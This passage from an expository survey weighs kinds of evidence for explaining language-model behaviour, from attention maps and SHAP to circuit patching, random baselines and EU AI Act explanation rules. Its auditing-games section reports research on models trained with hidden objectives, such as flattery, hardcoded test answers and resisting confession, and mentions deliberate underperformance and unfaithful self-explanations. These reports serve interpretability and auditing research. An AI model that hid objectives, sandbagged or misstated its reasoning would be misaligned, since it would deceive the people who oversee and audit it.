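Neither answer rules out carrying, however, because the school method also gives 98 for 39 plus 59, and 9 plus 9 leaves a 1 to carry just as 6 plus 9 does. A sharper test would swap in last digits that need no carrying, such as 1 and 2. If the model carries, the answer to 36 plus 59 should become 83, because the tens no longer receive the extra 1. If an approximate path independently puts the sum near 92, the answer should become 93. The current evidence against the model's explanation is that the graph contains no carrying step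 and that the approximate path remains when the last-digit path is suppressed. This is good evidence, but the graph could be missing a step that the features failed to capture.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The arithmetic case shows that a model's account of its method can differ from what it computes, but not how often this happens.

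Researchers have since applied these tools to other models, though not always to test a complete mechanism. Li and colleagues patched activations one block of layers at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each over 60 times the size of GPT-2 small, to get training answers for their explainers. The results show which activations changed an answer but don't test a proposed sequence of steps, so they are weaker evidence about mechanism than the arithmetic case. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* builds attribution graphs for models that take images as well as text, and human experts pick out the final circuit, which also needs to be confirmed by intervention.

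### The argument for giving interventions more weight

Many researchers give interventions inside a model more weight than attention maps, attribution scores or the model's own account. The argument has three premises:

1. The experiment changes the thing that the explanation names as the cause.
2. The explanation predicts what the change will do, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong.
3. The experimenter can make a similar change elsewhere and check that it doesn't have the same effect.

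If all three hold and the prediction comes true, rival explanations have to account for the result too, and many of them can't.

The first premise distinguishes these experiments from an attention map, which only records part of the computation. The distinction from SHAP and LIME is less clear, because they also intervene, by changing the prompt. The premise therefore favours internal interventions over SHAP and LIME only when the explanation is about an internal step.

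GPT-2's circuit illustrates the second premise. If the model finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, so the result supports the general procedure more than the role of any particular head. The answer of 91 in the arithmetic case shows that such predictions sometimes fail.

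The third premise matters because almost any change to a network will have some effect. Wang and colleagues also inserted equally long sentences that repeated the subject's name a third time. The model then preferred the wrong name in only 0.4% of cases, so the extra sentence itself did not cause the errors.

Ran-Milo and colleagues used controls throughout their 2026 study of GPT-2's attention sink, which they traced to the first position's encoding as processed by the first feed-forward block. When they swapped this processed signal between the first two positions, the average attention weight on the first position fell from 0.563 to 0.035. Swapping the original encodings in the same way left it at 0.557. The comparison shows that the sink depends on the feed-forward block's processing of the encoding, and that disturbing position information is not always enough to remove it.

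An experiment supports only the claims it could have refuted, so parts of the same circuit can deserve different degrees of confidence. The evidence for the S-inhibition heads is strong because reversing their signals reversed the model's preference. The evidence for the eight backup heads comes from their effect after an ablation, so it doesn't establish what most of them do in an ordinary forward pass.

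## Where mechanistic evidence falls short

Passing a test is weak evidence for an explanation if other explanations would also have passed. Wang and colleagues showed that 26 attention heads account for most of GPT-2 small's ability to pick the right name. Nobody knows how many other sets of heads would have done as well, because there are far too many to test, though researchers can test them all in a small enough network.

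### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR from simpler steps. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", then outputs 1 when the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then outputs 1 when either is true.

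The researchers ran every possible circuit on its own, where a circuit is any set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. Of these, 85 gave the right answer on every test input. For each of these circuits, the researchers then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as "or", that matched its activations. They found an average of 536 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

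They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with values from a run on a different input and compared the output with the algorithm's prediction. Both algorithms predicted every result, and in total there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons. An experimenter who had thought of only one algorithm and ran this test would have seen every prediction confirmed, with no sign that the other algorithm fitted equally well. The explanation of this network is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the evidence doesn't single one out.

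These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. But preferring the simplest explanation still left the researchers with more than one, and the two algorithms involve different intermediate steps between the network's input and its answer.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm to the network rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

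Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks. XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so an experimenter has few chances to catch a wrong explanation. The experiment on GPT-2's S-inhibition heads compared six combinations of signals, and fewer rival explanations could match all six results. But a language model also has far more components that a rival explanation could use, so the problem may not go away with scale.

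### Thousands of analyses of one task

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model that passes their tests, but they can repeat an analysis with different settings and see whether the conclusion changes. Mahale (2026) did this in *Explanation Multiplicity* for GPT-2 small on the same task of picking the indirect object, varying the method for scoring connections, the values that replace ablated activations, the corrupted prompts, the measure of success, the threshold for accepting a circuit, and the wording and sample of prompts. Every option came from published code.

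He planned 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven scoring methods crashed, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. A program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a short statement, modelled on the documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. The statement says whether the mechanism is mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it involves few or many components.

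When two analyses were compared, they led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, described a mechanism spread over many components, mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, described one with few components, mainly in the late layers. The measure of success was the most influential choice, but even if everyone used the same one, 59% of pairs would still lead to different statements.

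Much of this comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Mahale therefore also compared only circuits of equal size, and did the same for circuits drawn at random:

| Pairs compared | Discovered circuits that disagree | Random circuits that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, statement names only the layers | 27.1% | 38.2% |

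Discovered circuits are steadier than random circuits of the same size, so they carry information about the model. Random circuits look steadier in the top row only because a large random circuit touches nearly every component and therefore always gets the same statement.

The 27% is also an average of very different cases. The circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, over a third of the total, all got the same statement. At each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. For a researcher who reports a circuit of a few hundred connections, about half is a more relevant figure than 73% or 27%.

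Some of the disagreement is between circuits that nobody should have accepted. A third of the 7,561 had only 10 connections, and the least accurate circuits chose the correct name about 51% of the time, roughly as often as guessing would. But at every size, two circuits agreed on which prompts they got right hardly more often than chance would predict from their accuracy, so they are not different descriptions of one mechanism.

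The study is a single-author preprint on one model and one task, and Mahale had not yet repeated it on a second model as planned. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) reached a similar result in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They kept the settings fixed and repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the same prompts. Across three tasks and three models, the largest with about a billion parameters, the average overlap between two circuits was 56%. It was about 80% when they reworded the prompts instead. They also measured the exact effect of individual connections in GPT-2 small and found that it typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With the fast approximations that most circuit searches use, the variation was larger than the average, so a connection can easily pass the threshold in one sample and fall below it in the next.

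Both studies tested automated searches that estimate effects from gradients. The instability of these searches is a reason to doubt circuits supported only by an automated search. It has little bearing on Wang and colleagues' best-supported findings, such as the position signal, because they ran their interventions directly and tested individual heads in several ways.

### How features get their labels

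In an attribution graph, each sparse autoencoder or transcoder feature needs a label before anyone can read the graph. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often have a language model write the labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a typical procedure:

1. Collect texts in which the feature is active.
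2. Have a language model (here Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters) write a short description of what they have in common.
3. Show the model other texts with some tokens marked, and ask whether the marks fit the description.

A feature's label is therefore a model-written explanation. The model that writes it is at least given a record of the activations, unlike a chat model explaining its own answer. But the label's score measures only how well the label predicts when the feature is active, which Joshi and colleagues class as evidence of association.

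Mechanistic studies often include untested interpretations, the kind of evidence they are supposed to improve on. The experiment that swapped in California features supports the "Texas" label in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph. But a graph can have dozens of labelled nodes, and the labels that nobody has tested by intervention deserve much less confidence.

### Random baselines

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should check for similar false positives by running their method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and seeing whether it still returns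 an explanation.

Probes often succeed even on networks with random weights. In one paper's demonstration, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a randomised BERT with better than chance accuracy. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn which vectors go with praise. The sentiment is decodable even though the network has no mechanism for recognising it.

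Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, the labels for the random copies' features scored about as well as those for the trained models' features. The gap was larger in the smallest models. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell close to chance.

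A random network treats each word consistently, so it can produce features that are active only on one word, such as "Tuesday", and these are easy to label. The random copies' features were mostly active on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. The label scores did not reflect this difference in what the autoencoders had found.

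In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, along with versions whose feature directions or patterns of activity had to stay at, or close to, random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for their labels, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. On a test of whether changing features could edit one chosen fact without disturbing others, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. That test is an intervention, so a benchmark can use interventions and still fail to identify a good set of features.

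Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

These results are stronger evidence against the usual scores than against individual findings. Even the restricted autoencoders learned from the model's activations, because training still adjusted their unrestricted parts. A feature can also support a specific prediction, as the "Texas" features did, even if it isn't part of a uniquely correct decomposition of the model.

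### Activations the model would never produce

Patching can create activations that a model would not produce naturally, much as SHAP runs a model on inputs that nobody would send it. Suppose a model's natural activations, plotted on two axes, fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

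Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that replacing single coordinates of an activation can move it outside the region that natural activations occupy, for almost any shape of that region. They also measured three common kinds of intervention and found that all three moved activations away from their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it is a serious problem if the unusual activation triggers a part of the network that ordinary prompts never use, because the intervention may then produce the predicted answer through a mechanism that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

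Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting such routes in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in activation space along which patching switches the answer. In one task, the model had to choose between "he" and "she". When the planted routes pushed neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes on this task depended mainly on those routes. Measuring the distance between patched and natural activations did not expose the problem. On this task, the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were.

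Results for the unmodified models were more reassuring, with at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relying on neurons working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose to about 30% on a grammar task when the researchers excluded the most obvious directions from the search, though they can't confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism. Their check caught 80% to 94% of false successes when a planted route drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

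A control at a similar distance from natural activations can rule out general damage as the cause of a patching effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports patching Gemma 3 at two neighbouring positions whose activations before patching were almost equally close to the clean ones. Patching one position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, and patching the other restored none. The effect therefore depends on what the activation at that position encodes. The effect could still reach the output by an unusual route, since Liu and Chen's false successes also looked normal when measured by distance.

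### The sceptical case

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 commentary by Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers, argues that mechanistic interpretability is unlikely to work. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking single molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect large neural networks to be similarly hard to analyse from their smallest parts. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model should have been enough. A summary also leaves out rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

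The commentary adds that mechanistic methods have a poor record. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used another dataset. A months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla found components involved in one task, but they did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were deprioritizing sparse autoencoders after a simple baseline outperformed them at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

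The argument from size is convincing against a complete account of a large model, but weaker against an account of one behaviour. A one-sentence description of how GPT-2 small picks the right name was enough to predict a kind of prompt that causes more mistakes. The point about rare cases still applies, because the proposed circuit failed its strictest test of completeness.

The AI Frontiers commentary favors representation engineering, which Hendrycks has worked on himself. Researchers using this method look for patterns of activity across many neurons, then strengthen or weaken those patterns to steer the model. Using the results to explain the model's ordinary behavior raises the same doubts about unnatural activations and rival explanations.

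### What the replies concede

One response to such doubts is to use better statistics. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends repeating every circuit search on at least 100 resamples of the prompts and reporting how much the circuits overlap. It tentatively suggests a minimum average overlap of 80%, which its own experiments, at 56%, would not meet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds comparisons with randomised networks, which can take little compute. The probability that a trained model would score higher than all of 20 randomised copies by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

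Méloux, Portet and Peyrard concede that unstable circuits don't prove that several explanations fit equally well, since some of the variation may be noise that better methods would remove. A stable circuit doesn't prove that there is only one explanation either, because a search can return the same circuit every time and miss the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that more precise estimates can't solve this problem. It says researchers should report the whole set when several explanations fit, which means they can't claim to have found the mechanism.

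Researchers can also test an explanation on results they did not use to construct it. Such a test gives evidence about mechanism only if the explanation predicts the effects of interventions. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state which interventions a claim covers and when it should carry over to new conditions. They concede that these tests only rule out some explanations, leaving those that the available experiments can't tell apart. They compare the remaining explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

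Other researchers would judge a method by whether it helps with a task. According to Méloux and colleagues, critics of distributed alignment search objected that it can activate dormant pathways. Its defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That is enough for a developer who only wants to change the model's behaviour, but defending the method this way means giving up the claim that the explanation describes how the model normally works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a usefulness test also needs a baseline. In DeepMind's test of harmful intent, the baseline outperformed the autoencoders.

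## Which claims each kind of evidence can support

Critics and defenders of distributed alignment search were partly arguing about different claims. People who say a SHAP score or an attention map "explains" an answer could likewise mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Attention map | SHAP or LIME on the prompt | Model's own explanation | Intervention on activations | Test that would settle it |
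|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This passage affected the answer | Suggests passages to test | Ranks passages to test, but a score can differ from the effect of deletion | A mention is a lead; an omission means little | Can show where the passage's information went | Remove or replace the passage and run the model again, with similar edits elsewhere as controls |
| The model would answer differently if this changed | Almost nothing | Weak, unless the change is one of the deletions already run | Helps somewhat, but rarely gives the smallest change that works | Little, unless the change acts through a known component | Make that exact change in a new session |
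| This component carries the information | Shows where a head could take information from | Nothing about components | Nothing reliable | The main evidence | Patch in a different value and check that the output changes to match it, with a neighbouring component as a control |
| The model follows this procedure | Can suggest a step | Can rule out procedures that predict the wrong outputs | A hypothesis | The strongest evidence, though rivals may remain | Find an intervention for which rival procedures predict different outputs |
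| The model's stated reason was its reason | Very little | Can show that the reason points to words with no effect | This is the claim under test | Can check whether the named concept affects the answer | Change the stated reason and the suspected real one separately, and see which changes the answer |

The first two claims can be tested by doing what they describe, so a careful test shows whether they are true for that prompt. The other three claims involve an interpretation, so even after a successful test, other interpretations may still fit the result.

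Analysts can easily report a different claim from the one their evidence supports. Suppose that deleting a postcode from a loan application changes the model's answer. The postcode affected the answer, but the model may have used it as a proxy for the applicant's ethnicity or for local house prices. An analyst can test this without looking inside the model by substituting postcodes from areas with similar house prices but different ethnic populations. If the answer never changes, the ethnic explanation becomes less likely.

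### How much a result should change one's mind

Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives low income as its reason, while an auditor suspects that the applicant's gender was the real cause. Evidence favours income to the extent that it is more probable if income was the cause than if gender was. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem tells the auditor to multiply her earlier odds by it:

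$$\text{new odds} = \text{earlier odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{income})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{gender})}$$

All the figures in this table are invented. The last column assumes that the auditor starts with even odds.

| Evidence | Probability if income was the cause | Probability if gender was the cause | Likelihood ratio | New probability that income was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
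| The explanation gives low income as the reason | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| The explanation says that gender mattered | 1% | 15% | 0.07 | 6% |
| The rejection survives the removal of gender | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| The rejection disappears when gender is removed | 5% | 90% | 0.06 | 5% |

Low income is a respectable reason, and this model would probably have given it whether or not it was the real cause. Reading the explanation should therefore raise the auditor's confidence only from 50% to 53%. The removal test raises it to about 90%, because its result depends heavily on the real cause. Using both brings her to 91%, about one percentage point more than the test alone.

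A model's admission that it used a cue can be strong evidence even if the model usually leaves the cue out. In the table, the model mentions gender in only 15% of the cases where it mattered, but almost never in the others. If it also mentioned gender in 10% of the cases where it didn't matter, the admission would lower the probability of income only to 40%. This is why Siegel and colleagues counted how often models mention words that had no effect.

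The starting odds matter too, because an auditor who was 90% sure that gender was the cause would still be at about even odds after seeing that removing it didn't reverse the rejection. The calculation also assumes that either gender or income was the cause, but not both. If either alone was enough for a rejection, removing gender changes nothing and the auditor wrongly clears the model. She can check for this by raising the income and leaving the gender in place.

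Likelihood ratios have to come from experiments with planted cues. The rates in those experiments may differ from the rates for other causes, so an auditor should treat them as rough guides.

### Several methods with the same weakness

People often run several methods and take agreement as confirmation. Suppose three attribution methods each highlight a passage in 90% of the cases where it affected the answer and in 30% of the cases where it didn't. A highlight from one method has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability that the passage affected the answer from 50% to 75%. If the three methods make their errors independently, the ratios multiply to 27, and a highlight from all three raises the probability from 50% to 96%.

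But the false alarms might all come from prompts where deleting the passage leaves a broken sentence that disrupts the model's output. All three methods delete words, so they would give false alarms on the same prompts. If they always agree, the second and third methods add no evidence, and the probability stays at 75%. Agreement between attribution methods was poor evidence about GPT-2 for a similar reason, since they all explained the same probe.

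Explanations written by the same model share a weakness because the same training shaped them all. A second method is most useful if it would fail for a different reason. For example, deleting a passage can make the text incoherent, and patching can create an unnatural activation, but these two problems are unlikely to produce the same false result.

### Auditing games

Researchers can compare methods by hiding a behaviour in a model and seeing which tools help an auditor find it. In a game run by Marks and others (2025), three of four human teams detected a hidden objective in a model trained to exploit flaws in how it was scored. People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and others, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor.

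Sheshadri and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and further training made it less likely to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

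| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, such as writing the start of the model's reply | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Records of an automated audit (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five tools, including sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and a model trained to describe activations in words, worked on the model's internals. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

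Internal tools worked best when they gave the agent an idea it could test by prompting. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts on one such model. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. With each of two prompting tools, it succeeded in 15. In another case, the hidden behaviour was faking solutions by hardcoding the test answers. The features pointed to the format of programming problems, and the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

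The comparison was somewhat uneven because the sparse autoencoder tool read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the best prompting tools could write new prompts from the agent's hints. Some of their advantage may therefore come from better prompts. A stronger agent might also make better use of the internal evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults emerged in ordinary training. They also cite a game by Taylor and others (2025) in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

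*AuditBench* measures how well tools help an agent discover what a model tends to do. It doesn't test claims about which computation produces that behaviour, so the results don't count against patching as evidence of mechanism. None of the 13 set-ups included attention maps, SHAP or LIME. The results do suggest that an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour should start with many varied prompts.

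### Where the simpler methods fit

Someone who can use a model only through a company's interface can't patch its activations. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a newsletter post, argues that SHAP and LIME are still suitable in this case. The post treats a language model as a classifier that chooses the next token from its vocabulary, so methods that explain classifiers by changing their inputs can be applied to it without access to the weights. The post also claims that mechanistic interpretability hasn't delivered, especially for users. Its author sells a book on SHAP, but the point about access still holds.

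These methods are also harder to use on closed models. According to Mindful Modeler, GPT-5 and Claude don't provide log probabilities, and some other models provide them only for the most likely tokens. Without log probabilities, the analyst may see only whether the top answer changed, so a passage would appear to have no effect even if removing it lowered that answer's probability from 95% to 60%. She can estimate the probability by sampling the answer 100 times, with a typical error of about five percentage points. But SHAP already needs at least a couple of hundred runs, and this sampling would multiply that number by 100. For most questions about one passage, it takes fewer runs to delete the passage and sample answers with and without it.

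Grouping text reduces the number of runs needed to test a long document. For a contract with 20 sections of 30 sentences each, deleting every sentence separately takes 600 runs. Deleting each section, then each sentence of the section that mattered most, takes 50, but it can miss a fact that appears in two sections because deleting one leaves the other in place. An analyst can also replace a group instead of deleting it. Swapping one place name for another keeps the sentence natural, but as Mindful Modeler notes, it changes the interpretation. The result shows the effect of naming this place instead of another, not the effect of naming a place at all.

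Scores for a long answer need more care. Software can score each prompt token's effect on each answer token, but it keeps the earlier answer tokens fixed when it scores a later one. If a word in the prompt makes the model begin with "No", and the rest of the sentence follows from "No", that word may therefore get almost no credit for the rest.

The simpler methods are also an easy way to find ideas to test, as attention maps were for induction heads and LIME was for the classifier that relied on the word "Posting".

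Readers without technical training can understand a highlighted sentence much more easily than a patching experiment, but they still need to know what the highlighting means. Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution scores are meaningful only relative to the choices behind them, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. For a lay reader, one sentence may be enough, such as "We removed each paragraph in turn and measured how much less likely the answer became."

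### When a language model describes the scores

Some systems have a language model turn SHAP or LIME scores into a prose explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues see this as a way to make technical explanations accessible, but warn, citing Serafim and others (2025), that the prose can overstate what the scores show, leave things out or include invented causal claims.

The Shapley values for "not bad" are +0.5 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad". A language model explaining them could easily write: "The word 'bad' counted slightly against the review, so the score would have been higher without it. The model recognised that 'not' reverses its meaning." Saying that "bad" counted slightly against the review is a loose but acceptable reading of −0.1. The claim that the score would have been higher without "bad" is false, because deleting the word lowers the score by 0.6. The Shapley values also can't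 show that the model recognised a reversal of meaning, since a program that merely looks up whole texts would give the same values. The explanation also omits that each value is an average over the two orders in which the words can be added.

A model that describes results in prose can also make a strange result look sensible. If LIME ranks "Posting" first for a message about religion, the model might leave the word out or give a plausible reason for it, and the reader would miss the fault that LIME had exposed.

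Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting the narrator's instructions, giving it a fixed output format and verifying the text. A program can use the scores to check that the prose names the highest-scoring words and gets their signs right. Checking a claim about the effect of deleting text requires deleting the text and rerunning the model. The narrator could describe the result of that test instead of the scores: "Without the sentence about employment, the model approved 18 of 20 applications." This is as easy to read as a description of SHAP scores, and anyone with access to the model can check it.

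### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 86*, text as of 27 July 2026). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include employment, education and access to essential services (*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). The person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

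Providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, have a separate duty to document them. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must cover, including the system's general logic, its main design choices, and the technical measures that help the organisations using it interpret its outputs.

Neither text prescribes a method. No interpretability method can explain the system's role in the procedure, because that depends on how the organisation used the output, for example whether an employee reviewed it. Claims about the main elements of a decision are closer to the first two claims in the table at the start of this section, and a company could support them by changing the application and running the system again. A SHAP chart or the model's own explanation might seem clear and meaningful without being accurate.

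A provider could describe a system's "general logic" by explaining its design and purpose, without identifying a circuit, although the phrase sounds more like a claim about procedure. If a provider does submit a circuit, Mahale proposes accepting a statement based on it only if a large majority of defensible analyses lead to that statement. The most common statement about GPT-2 small came from 41% of the analyses, which is below even his most lenient threshold of 80%.

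The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable but not the wording of Article 86 or Annex IV. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies. The main duties for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers' duty to prepare the Annex IV documentation starts on the same later dates.

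It is less clear whether a rejected loan applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The article is in a chapter that the amendment didn't postpone, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply to these uses until December 2027. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
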